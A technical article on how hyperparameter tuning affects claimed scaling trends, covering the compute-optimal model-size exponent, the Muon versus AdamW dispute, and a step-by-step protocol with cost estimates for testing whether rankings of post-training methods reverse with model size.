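Pretraining researchers have already retested two disputed findings about scale by tuning settings for each model size. One concerns how large a model should be for a given amount of compute, and the other is about whether newer optimizers lose their advantage over AdamW as models grow.

### How model size should grow with compute

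A fixed amount of compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. The best model size grows roughly as $C^a$, where $C$ is the compute, but two influential papers gave different values for $a$. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) put it at 0.88 and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at 0.5. With ten times the compute, the optimal model has 7.6 times as many parameters and uses only 1.3 times as much text under the 2020 rule, compared with 3.2 times as much of each under the 2022 rule. The 2020 rule influenced the size of GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla by their own rule, and it outperformed larger models that had used similar compute.

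Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning rate schedule had caused the disagreement, because the earlier study had not matched the schedule to the length of each run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reproducing the 2020 result on two datasets, with models of 5 to 901 million parameters, and then removing the possible causes one at a time.

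| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| + output layer counted in the compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| + warm-up scaled to model size | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| + learning rate decay fitted to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned by size, without the decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The biggest single correction comes from counting the computation in the output layer, which the 2020 study had left out, and not from changing settings. That layer accounts for about 10% of the total computation in the larger models and 90% in the smallest.

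The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises to its peak, lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every size. That was longer than the best run length for some small models, so they had to train on extra text to finish it. As a result, the best amount of text seemed to grow very slowly with compute, and the best model size very fast. The batch size caused a similar problem because, at about 524,000 tokens per batch, the small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

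The warm-up and the optimizer settings together account for a little more than half of the gap between the two exponents. The order of the corrections hardly affects the share due to tuning. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer without fixing the other two problems, the exponent on RefinedWeb fell from 0.84 to 0.72, about the same drop as when they tuned it last.

Learning rate decay, the explanation originally proposed, lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the tuned runs matched Hoffmann and colleagues' result without it. Decay did substantially reduce the loss, even at large budgets, but presumably by similar amounts for the different model sizes compared at each budget. A setting can therefore greatly affect performance without explaining a disputed trend. The warm-up and tuning corrections each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at small budgets and hardly at all at large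 ones.

Porian and colleagues swept settings only on their smaller models and with 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. The chosen settings might favor that rule, although a further analysis suggested the effect was small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 guidance held up when its methods and data were perturbed.

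The sweep took about a third more compute than one scaling experiment with a fixed schedule. In hindsight, sweeping only models of up to 57 million parameters would have given similar settings with about 7% of the sweep's compute.

### Learning rates by size and training length

Run length affects the best learning rate at least as much as model size does. Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons*, trained more than 250 models and fitted this rule to those with 0.76 to 2.7 billion parameters:

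$$\eta^* = 1.55\times10^{-3}\; N^{-0.23}\, D^{-0.32}$$

The best learning rate is 1.7 times lower for a model ten times as large and 2.1 times lower for ten times as many training tokens. Developers usually increase both together, so an apparent effect of size can be mostly an effect of training length. When Bjorck and colleagues used μP, the best rate still fell with more tokens, so μP does not remove the dependence on length.

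They also estimated the best learning rate for Llama-1 7B, which Meta had trained on a trillion tokens at a rate of 3×10⁻⁴. They trained the same architecture on 25 to 100 billion tokens and extrapolated to a trillion, which gave a best rate of 1.15×10⁻⁴. Meta's rate would then have been 2.6 times too high, which they estimated raised the loss by at most 0.027. However, they extrapolated the best rate along a straight line to ten times the length of their longest run, and Yang and colleagues later found that this method gives rates that are too low for long runs. Meta's rate may therefore have been closer to the best one than they estimated.

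If the number of tokens grows in proportion to model size, the rule implies that the best rate falls as $N^{-0.55}$. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, found nearly the same exponent for AdamW, −0.52, in models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The exponent was −0.42 for Muon and −0.62 for their own optimizer, ADANA. With these exponents, a tenfold increase in size lowers the best rate by a factor of 3.3 for AdamW, 2.6 for Muon and 4.2 for ADANA. Applying AdamW's exponent to Muon would therefore put Muon's rate off by about 25%, which is too little to matter much on its own. The error grows with the range of sizes.

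### Does Muon's advantage shrink with size?

Papers on new optimizers often report that they train models up to twice as fast as AdamW. In a benchmark first published in September 2025, Wen and colleagues traced much of this speedup to weak baselines. Several papers had used AdamW with the GPT-3 recipe's settings, and tuning only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Against tuned AdamW, the speedup of Muon and similar optimizers shrank from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew. An extrapolation puts Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, which would reverse their ranking.

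Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, replied that the decline comes from poorly scaled settings. They tuned AdamW, Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, at 190 million parameters. For larger models, they scaled the learning rate by μP and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. All three newer optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the learning rate and weight decay the same at every size, the advantage quickly disappeared. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works for AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1.

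Weight decay is the likely weak point. Each step shrinks the weights by the learning rate times the decay coefficient. AdamW's best learning rate falls as models get wider, so a constant coefficient shrinks the weights of wide models less. Under μP, Muon's learning rate for the hidden layers stays the same, so its coefficient has to fall to have the same effect. Wen and colleagues retuned weight decay at larger sizes for AdamW but not for Muon, because one value had come within 0.0064 nats of the best loss at every size in their initial sweeps.

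A small error in loss can produce a large error in the estimated speedup. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. By that conversion, the difference between speedups of 1.1 and 1.4 corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 1.2%. The tolerance of 0.0064 nats corresponds to about 4% of the compute, which is too little to explain the whole decline in speedup at the sizes where Muon's settings were swept. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's settings were extrapolated and could be further from optimal.

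The reply doesn't settle the question, because Qiu and colleagues didn't run full sweeps on their larger models either. They only tried halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay, and found no improvement. They also used batches of 0.12 million tokens, while the benchmark they were answering used at least 0.4 million.

Changing the batch size can reverse the ranking of optimizers even when each one is tuned. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) tuned five optimizers separately at each batch size. SOAP was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it came third, 0.021 nats behind Shampoo. They also prove, for a simplified model of training, that the ranking of two optimizers can change with gradient noise even if each has its optimal learning rate and momentum. Two careful studies can therefore rank optimizers differently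 because they used different batch sizes.

Later studies of model size point in both directions.

- Ferbach and colleagues fitted a separate learning rate rule for each optimizer and still found that Muon's gain shrank towards 2.6 billion parameters, while ADANA's held or grew.
- *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports nearly identical scaling exponents for AdamW and Muon, which implies a constant advantage. At one target loss, Muon needed 1.55 times less compute.
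- *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) considers the decline probably real, because larger models may learn features that do part of the optimizer's work. It also estimates that differences in tuning AdamW can shift a measured speedup by 0.2 to 0.3, about the size of the whole dispute.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author as the original benchmark, suggests that the problem lies in how weight decay controls the size of the weights. It again reports a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. The gain rose to between 20% and 30% with Hyperball, a method that fixes the norms of the weight matrices and their updates. With Hyperball, the best learning rate also varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the widths and depths tested, compared with 2 to 4 under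 weight decay. Because Hyperball changes the optimizer, the larger gain is not due to better tuning alone.

Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) found in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP beat AdamW on models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, which counts against the predicted reversal at 7 billion. But they transferred learning rates between optimizers by matching update sizes, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider wrong for Muon, so the runs don't measure the gap between tuned optimizers.

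As of late 2026, there is good evidence that weak baselines inflated the early claims and that badly scaled settings can make Muon's advantage vanish. It is still unclear whether the advantage declines at larger sizes when both optimizers are fully tuned. The answer also depends on how speed is measured. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every comparison on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models by measured training time. Muon also lost more when researchers could try only one randomly chosen setting, with an expected regret of 13.7% against 7.5% for AdamW.

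### A trend that changes direction after tuning

Using the same setting at every model size can even reverse the apparent trend with size. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) compared Muon with constant weight decay to a version whose weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. The table shows the second version's advantage in loss, measured in bits per byte.

| Active parameters | Lead at the shared setting | Lead after tuning |
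|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 |

The advantage shrinks with model size at the shared setting but grows with size after tuning. The shared weight decay was too strong for both versions, particularly the constant one, but less so for larger models. Tuning removes about 90% of the advantage at the smallest size, and that result is solid because Xin confirmed the small remaining advantage with four pairs of runs. The growth after tuning is much less certain because the models are tiny, the two larger sizes had one run per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the tested range. The increase from 0.0036 to 0.0051 is also only about one and a half times the variation expected between single runs.

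### What carries over to post-training

The same mechanism operates in post-training comparisons that use one configuration for all sizes. The 2020 scaling study used settings that hurt small models most, while unscaled settings for Muon hurt large models most. In both cases, the uneven harm looked like an effect of scale.

The exponents fitted in pretraining don't carry over to post-training. The best DPO learning rate for Qwen3-8B was at least four times as high on UltraFeedback as on Dolci, where the runs were 4.3 times as long. The pretraining exponent for run length predicts a factor of only 1.6. The datasets also differed, but using the pretraining rule to convert one rate into the other would have missed the best setting by a wide margin.

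Pretraining researchers can also locate the best setting much more precisely, because they tune on a smooth loss measured over a lot of text. For a model with 350 million parameters, Bjorck and colleagues fitted parabolas that explained at least 99.5% of the variance in loss, and the estimated best learning rate varied by only a few percent across random seeds. By contrast, with the curvature of 6 from the invented examples, a learning rate 2.6 times too high or too low lowers the benchmark score by about one point. That is no more than the standard error of a GSM8K score near 85%, so single runs can't reliably distinguish such a rate from the best one. Tuning on validation loss instead wouldn't solve this in general, because in DPO it predicted benchmark scores poorly.

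Finally, pretraining researchers can train their own series of models. Porian and colleagues trained 16 sizes from random weights on the same data, so they could follow a trend across many points. Post-training researchers usually start from a few released checkpoints whose training histories they did not choose. Those histories can affect a ranking. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW does better in fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data. If the small and large checkpoints had different amounts of pretraining relative to their size, tuning every post-training setting would still not isolate the effect of parameter count.

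## How to test whether a reversal is real

To test a reversal, researchers have to find each method's best tuned performance at each model size and measure the gaps between methods precisely enough to distinguish a change in ranking from noise. The seven steps here start with the hyperparameter sweep because all the others depend on it. Many spurious reversals should disappear by the third step, and the later steps matter mainly for the reversals that remain.

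### 1. Sweep until the optimum is interior

Researchers should sweep the learning rate for every method at every size. If the method has a β or KL coefficient, they should vary it in the same sweep, because tuning one setting while the other stays at a poor value can produce a false peak. Batch size can usually be tuned later. When Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-1B with PiSSA at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, the best of three batch sizes gave 16.1%, while tuning the learning rate at any one of those batch sizes gave about 20.6%.

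An optimum is interior if the settings on every side of it score lower by more than the noise. If the best setting is at an edge, Mahadik and colleagues advise extending the range before treating it as the optimum. A grid of three learning rates and three values of β has only one interior point, so most sweeps of that size will need an extension. If the budget doesn't allow one, the measured peak is a lower bound on the method's best score. If the method wins anyway, it would also win with a wider range, but if it loses, the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

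The search range can determine the result even when a study has plenty of runs. When Cooper and colleagues tuned the constant ε in their image classification experiment, Adam's deficit disappeared. To find a range for ε, they kept raising it until Adam's accuracy began to fall, which took them to values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², compared with the usual default of 10⁻⁸. At these values, ε is far larger than the gradient estimate that Adam normally divides each step by, so Adam behaves almost like gradient descent with momentum. A wide enough range can therefore turn one method into another. Similarly, a preference loss with an added SFT term becomes nearly identical to SFT when that term has a large weight. Researchers should decide before the sweep which settings belong to the method.

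Cooper and colleagues also formalized the problem by imagining an adversary with a fixed computing budget who picks the search ranges and random seeds and can discard unwelcome results. A procedure is unsafe if the adversary could use it to lead an honest reader to either of two opposite conclusions. Their defense is to draw a conclusion only when many separate searches agree. They ran 200 random trials per optimizer, repeatedly drew small samples from the results and recorded each sample's majority verdict. In 78.8% of the draws, the verdict was that plain gradient descent does not beat Adam. A researcher would accept that verdict if they required 75% agreement, but would draw no conclusion if they required 80%.

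A simple way to test a reversal is to repeatedly drop some settings at random from each sweep, find the best of the rest, and record which method leads at each model size. If the leader at a given size often changes between repeats, the sweeps are too small to support a ranking.

### 2. Compare the tuned peaks and the whole curves

If the same method has the higher peak at both sizes and the gaps exceed the noise, the reversal is spurious. If the peaks change order between sizes, the reversal may still be real.

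A peak is more believable when the learning rates on either side also score well than when it is isolated. The researcher can also fit a parabola through the best point and its two neighbors to estimate the peak between grid points. In the Gemma-3-1B runs with a batch size of 64, LoRA scored 19.7, 20.5 and 19.8 around its best learning rate, and PiSSA scored 19.5, 20.7 and 20.6. The fitted peaks are 20.5 for LoRA and 20.8 for PiSSA, so the fit adds about 0.1 points to PiSSA's best score and nothing to LoRA's. The correction would be larger on a coarser grid or a steeper curve.

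Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also makes a method look better than it is. Suppose nine settings are equally good and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of σ. The highest of the nine scores will be about 1.5σ above the true value on average. If σ is 1 point for one method and 2 points for another, the noisier method's best score will be inflated by about 1.5 points more. Real sweeps include some clearly bad settings, so fewer than nine are likely to score highest and the bias is smaller.

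This bias can create a reversal by itself. Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B at both sizes. A's σ is 0.5 at both sizes, while B's is 2 on the small model and 0.5 on the large one. After a sweep over nine equally good settings, B appears to lead by 1.2 points on average at the small size, and A by 1 point at the large size.

Researchers can remove this selection bias by retraining each winning setting with fresh seeds and reporting only the new scores. Averaging in the original score would bring part of the bias back. The new score is unbiased for the chosen setting, but that setting may not be the best one. Choosing the wrong setting is more likely when a method is noisy, so after this correction noise tends to lower a method's score slightly. Using the same test questions to choose settings and compare methods causes a similar bias, which researchers can avoid by using a different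 set of questions for each step.

### 3. Swap the settings

Next, the researcher runs each model size with the settings used at the other size. If one method leads at both sizes with the smaller model's settings, and the other leads at both sizes with the larger model's, the ranking depends on the settings rather than on model size. The observed reversal is then spurious, unless the methods' best scores after tuning also change order between sizes.

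Lee and colleagues' sweeps contain a clear example, with batch size in place of model size. Many researchers raise the learning rate along with the batch size. Suppose one of them used learning rates of 1.1×10⁻⁴ for batches of 16 and 1.1×10⁻³ for batches of 128.

| Learning rate | LoRA, batch 16 | PiSSA, batch 16 | LoRA, batch 128 | PiSSA, batch 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 18.4 | 20.6 | 13.7 | 18.6 |
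| 1.1×10⁻³ | 11.7 | 8.4 | 20.3 | 16.9 |

PiSSA would lead by 2.2 points with small batches, and LoRA would lead by 3.4 points with large ones. The swap shows that PiSSA leads at the lower learning rate and LoRA at the higher one, whatever the batch size. With tuned learning rates, PiSSA leads by less than a point at both batch sizes.

A reversal that appears under both hyperparameter settings may be real, but this is weaker evidence than a reversal that disappears under one of them. The methods may have different optimal settings, and the two tested settings could both fall in the range where that difference reverses the ranking. The only way to rule this out is to tune each method at each model size and compare the best results.

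If all methods and sizes were run on the same hyperparameter grid, the swap needs no new runs. Swapping each method's own best setting between sizes is also useful, and Mahadik and colleagues did this for DPO across five sizes. If the swap hurts one method much more than the other, a study that tuned only the small model would have favored the method that was hurt less.

### 4. Estimate the interaction

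The interaction is the change in the gap between the methods as model size changes. With the fresh-seed averages of methods A and B at the small size $S$ and the large size $L$, it is

$$I = \big(\bar A_L - \bar B_L\big) - \big(\bar A_S - \bar B_S\big)$$

Its standard error has one part from training and one from the test questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}(I) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_{AL}^2 + s_{BL}^2 + s_{AS}^2 + s_{BS}^2}{n} + q_L^2 + q_S^2}$$

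Each $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds for one method at one size, and $n$ is the number of fresh seeds. The $q$ terms are the standard errors of the gap due to the choice of questions, estimated by comparing the two methods question by question. The formula treats the question errors at the two sizes as independent. If both sizes are evaluated on the same questions, it is more accurate to compute the change in the gap for each question and use the spread of those values.

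If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points and the question error is 0.95 points, which is plausible for GSM8K, two fresh seeds give $I$ a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gap then has to change by about 5 points to stand out clearly. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' tuned models, the gap between SimPO and ASFT changed by 6.9 points from 3B to 8B, and the gap between DPO and IPO changed by 1.6. Only the first change would meet that threshold.

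A large interaction shows a real scale effect but doesn't prove a reversal. For a reversal, A has to lead clearly at one size and B at the other. With the same numbers, each gap has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so it should be at least 3.5 points. If A leads by 7 at the small size and trails by 1 at the large one, its advantage has shrunk, but B's lead at the large size is unproven. An interaction near zero with a wide error range is also inconclusive, because the study may have had too few seeds.

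The seeds must change the order of the training data, which they did not do in Li's original runs. Two seeds give a very poor estimate of the spread, so it helps to pool the estimates from all four combinations of method and size.

### 5. Compare at equal KL divergence

Two methods with the same β can produce models that differ greatly in how far they move from the starting model, so the researcher should also use sampled answers to estimate each trained model's KL divergence from the starting model. This also works for SFT and SimPO, whose losses contain no reference model. The researcher can then plot score against KL for every run and checkpoint and compare the methods at the same KL.

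If the ranking reverses at a shared β but not at equal KL, one method probably drifted further at one of the sizes. If it reverses both at equal KL and at the tuned peaks, the methods gain different amounts from the same drift. A reversal at the tuned peaks but not at equal KL is still a real scale effect, and it can happen because one method keeps improving at a KL where the other has begun to get worse.

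When Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted AlpacaEval score against KL for their Llama 3.1 8B runs, the pairwise losses still reached higher scores, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Losses based on log-odds, such as ORPO, did not start near zero KL even at high β, because they don't constrain the model to stay close to the reference. Some methods may therefore have no runs at low KL to include in an equal-KL comparison.

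Comparing methods at equal KL is most useful when done separately at each model size, because equal KL doesn't make different sizes equivalent. The same drift hurt the smallest Pythia model more than the larger ones, and KL summed over whole answers grows with their length.

### 6. Repeat with another metric and another dataset

Testing a reversal on a second metric takes relatively little compute because it needs only new evaluations of the same models. The researcher should choose the best settings again for each metric, since they can differ even when only the benchmark weighting changes. When Mahadik and colleagues gave chat and static benchmarks equal total weight instead of weighting all eleven benchmarks equally, the selected DPO learning rate fell from 2×10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶ at 4B and from 10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻⁷ at 8B.

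A reversal that appears under only one scoring rule, such as SimPO's rise over DPO in Li's study, is a finding about that rule. If two judge models disagree about the settings, Mahadik and colleagues recommend having people assess the answers before making consequential decisions.

Testing on a second dataset requires another full sweep, because at the larger sizes the best DPO settings for Dolci were a poor guide to the best settings for UltraFeedback. If the reversal appears on only one dataset after retuning, it may still be real there, but it depends on the data as well as the model size.

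### 7. Predict a held-out size

With only two model sizes, any other difference between the checkpoints can look like an effect of size. Researchers can check for this by testing a third size. They use the gaps at the first two sizes to predict which method will lead at the third and by how much, and record the prediction before tuning both methods there. An intermediate size from the same family is the safest choice, because its tuned gap should fall between the other two. If it doesn't, something else about the checkpoints, such as their pretraining or answer format, probably caused the reversal.

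Predicting a larger size is more informative but riskier, particularly if the researcher also extrapolates the settings. Kalra and Barkeshli measure that risk for pretraining. They fit response curves at several widths $n$. Suppose that the loss still to be gained by widening the model shrinks as $n^{-a}$, the best log learning rate approaches its limit as $n^{-b}$, and the curvature changes as $n^{c}$. The penalty for reusing a smaller model's rate, relative to the loss still to be gained, then scales as

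$$n^{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = a - 2b + c$$

A negative κ means that errors in the learning rate matter less as models grow. One series trained under μP had a κ of −2.64. In the same study, weight decay made the curves easier to predict but made errors more harmful when the number of training tokens grew with model size. So a precise fit doesn't guarantee that extrapolation errors will do little harm. Estimating κ for post-training would require several model sizes and scores much less noisy than those from most benchmarks.

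### Equal tuning budgets and the best of k trials

A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of tuning trials, but this doesn't account for earlier tuning experience. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) note in *Show Your Work* that people may already have spent years narrowing the useful hyperparameter ranges for a popular method. Ten trials of DPO therefore benefit from experience that doesn't yet exist for a new loss.

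Their proposal is to report the expected best score for every budget up to the number of trials actually run. Let $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$ be the sorted scores from $N$ random trials. The chance that $k$ random draws are all at or below the $j$-th score is about $(j/N)^k$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } k] \approx \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_{(j)}\left[\left(\frac{j}{N}\right)^{k} - \left(\frac{j-1}{N}\right)^{k}\right]$$

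This directly gives the kind of average that Teja S and colleagues obtained by repeated sampling. However, Tang, Lee and colleagues proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) that the estimate is too low on average for $k$ above 1, because it allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Their unbiased version replaces the bracket with $\binom{j-1}{k-1}/\binom{N}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ different trials in which the $j$-th score is the highest.

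Suppose five trials of method A score 50, 52, 60, 70 and 78, and five trials of method B score 66, 68, 70, 72 and 74.

| Budget k | A, Dodge | B, Dodge | A, unbiased | B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 70.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 67.9 | 71.6 | 69.4 | 72.0 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 73.2 | 72.9 | 76.4 | 73.6 |
| 5 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 78.0 | 74.0 |

B is better with one or two trials, and A is better with more. The two formulas give different winners at three trials. In a simulation by Tang and colleagues, the bias also led to the wrong winner for budgets of 20 to 25 trials.

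Dodge and colleagues found that the tuning budget also changed which model ranked higher on a film-review sentiment test. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with up to 10 trials, and a convolutional neural network did better with more. A study that gave the small model 30 trials and the large one 5 could therefore report that the ranking changes with model size when the change came only from the budget.

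These curves are uncertain when they rest on few trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew two samples of 25 trials from the same search results for two text classifiers. One sample indicated that the second classifier would eventually overtake the first, but the other indicated that it never would. The common bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials, doesn't fix this because it can't produce a score above the best one observed. In tests by Tang and colleagues, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20.

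Lourie and colleagues instead bound the whole distribution of single-trial scores and use those bounds to draw a band around the median best score at each budget. They suggest calling the evidence strong if the two methods' bands do not overlap over a substantial range of budgets, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimate, and weak if only one band does. Their worked example used 48 trials per method. A sweep of nine settings would give very wide bands, and nine random trials have a 39% chance of missing the best tenth of the search space.

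Lourie and colleagues advise multiplying the number of trials by the compute per run when comparing models of different sizes. This is right for someone choosing which size to train. A test of a reversal should instead give each method the same number of trials at both sizes, so that the large model isn't tuned less thoroughly than the small one.

### What the test costs

Sweeping nine settings for each of two methods at two sizes takes 36 runs. Rerunning the best setting from each of the four sweeps with two new seeds adds eight, for a total of 44.

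In Mahadik and colleagues' experiments, a DPO run took about 32 GPU-hours at 1.7B and 165 at 14B. The 44 runs would therefore take around 4,300 GPU-hours if the second method needed as much compute as DPO. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $13,000 before evaluation, with the 14B model accounting for 84% of it. With UltraFeedback's shorter runs, the same plan would take about 520 GPU-hours.

Stopping weak runs early saves compute. After 600 of 2,031 steps, or about 30% of training, the ranking of settings on all eleven benchmarks already resembled the final one, with rank correlations of 0.85, 0.90, 0.85, 0.76 and 0.63 from the smallest model to the largest. At 4B, the leading setting at that point was also the best at the end of training, while copying the best setting from the full grid at 1.7B gave the worst possible result.

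Suppose a researcher pauses all 36 sweep runs at 30% and finishes only the best three in each group of nine. The first stage uses as much compute as 10.8 full runs, the second 8.4, and the fresh seeds 8, for a total of about 27 full runs instead of 44. For the 1.7B and 14B models, this saves roughly 1,650 GPU-hours, minus the compute used for the extra evaluations. The runs should follow the full-length learning rate schedule and resume from where they paused, because a short run with its own schedule is a different experiment.

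Early stopping saves the most compute at 14B, but it is least reliable there because the correlation is the lowest of the five. Stopping even earlier is also risky. On UltraFeedback at 1.7B, the correlation for chat benchmarks was 0.08 after about 20% of training and 0.72 after 30%. Early stopping could also favor whichever method learns faster at first, so keeping the best three settings of each method is safer than keeping the best six overall.

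A search algorithm can also choose which settings to try next. Mahadik and colleagues compared four such algorithms with random search, using simulations that interpolate between their finished runs. TPE and CQR choose new settings from the results of completed runs. ASHA stops weak runs early, and BOHB combines the two ideas. Each simulated search trained two models at a time for as long as eight full runs take, or about sixteen runs' worth of computing. The table shows the gain over random search in the average standardized chat score, for each way of interpolating. An asterisk marks gains whose 95% interval excludes zero.

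| Interpolation | TPE | CQR | ASHA | BOHB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.08* | 0.10* |
| Nearest run | 0.04 | 0.09* | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Three nearest runs | 0.06* | 0.11* | 0.04* | 0.05* |
| Five nearest runs | 0.09* | 0.16* | 0.02 | 0.06* |

CQR is the only algorithm with a clear gain in every row. In the Gaussian process simulations, the gains were largest at 8B and 14B and almost absent at 1.7B. With a budget of about two full runs, no algorithm did detectably better than random search, because the budget usually ran out before the algorithm could use any results. All the gains are small, at most 0.16 of a standard deviation. Random search or a grid also has an advantage for comparing methods, because the formulas for the best of $k$ trials assume independent random trials, and these algorithms choose each trial based on earlier ones.

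Tuning only the losing method at each size takes even less compute. Dodge and colleagues point out that if a method with a small tuning budget beats one with a large budget, giving the winner more tuning would not change the conclusion. Suppose that A leads at the small size and B at the large size, both at default settings. The researcher tunes B at the small size and A at the large size, which takes two sweeps, or 18 runs. If both still lose clearly, the reversal is genuine within the ranges searched. Picking the highest score from each sweep favors the tuned methods, so the result is stronger evidence if they lose anyway. If either catches up, the winner at that size needs tuning too. It makes sense to start with the small model, because its sweep uses a small share of the compute, and if A's lead disappears there, half of the evidence for the reversal is gone.

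### Defaults, affordability and ease of tuning

Many people use default settings, which is a fair reason to compare methods without tuning them. Such a comparison must use each method's own recommended defaults, and the claim should name them. A user of one library may be better off with DPO at 1.5B and SimPO at 7B, even if better defaults would remove the difference. But the result applies only to that library, and it could stop holding if a default changes.

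Sometimes a default is good enough. Lourie and colleagues compared tuning every setting of a language classifier with leaving the number of epochs at three. After adjusting for compute, they found weak evidence that the default did better. The same check could show which post-training settings can be left at their defaults, though for a claim about scale, a default has to pass at both model sizes.

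A stronger objection is that the test costs too much. A university group may be able to afford one 14B run but not 22, and a rule that only large companies can follow would leave many useful results unpublished. Tuning only the losing methods, using a smaller dataset or choosing a smaller pair of sizes makes the test cheaper. If it is still too expensive, the researcher can still publish the comparison as a result at one hyperparameter setting and leave the cause of the reversal open.

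The third objection is that sensitivity to tuning is itself a property of a method, and comparing only the best tuned scores hides it. The curve of expected best scores addresses this by showing results after both few and many tuning trials. If the ranking reverses with model size at three trials but not at thirty, one method has become easier or harder to tune relative to the other, which may well be an effect of scale. The curve still depends on the search range, so a method can look sensitive to tuning merely because its developers searched a very wide range.

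### What a paper should report

Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference against a list of reporting items. While 74% of the papers gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range searched. None reported everything on the list. Without the range and the number of trials, readers can't tell whether a setting was tuned or chosen without a search.

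A paper that reports a reversal with model size should give, for each method at each size:

- the range of every setting it searched, how the researchers chose that range, and which settings they fixed;
- the number of runs, the search method and the rule for stopping runs early;
- the score of every run, including failures, so that readers can draw the response curves and recompute the expected best scores;
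- the best setting, with a mark if it lies at the edge of the range;
- the metric and the questions used to choose settings, and those used to compare methods;
- the fresh-seed scores of the winning setting, separate from the sweep;
- the KL divergence from the starting checkpoint, the number of training steps, and whether the run used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

A paper that claims a reversal should report the gap between methods at each model size and the interaction between method and size, all with error estimates that account for variation across both seeds and test questions. The abstract should state the tuning budget along with the ranking.
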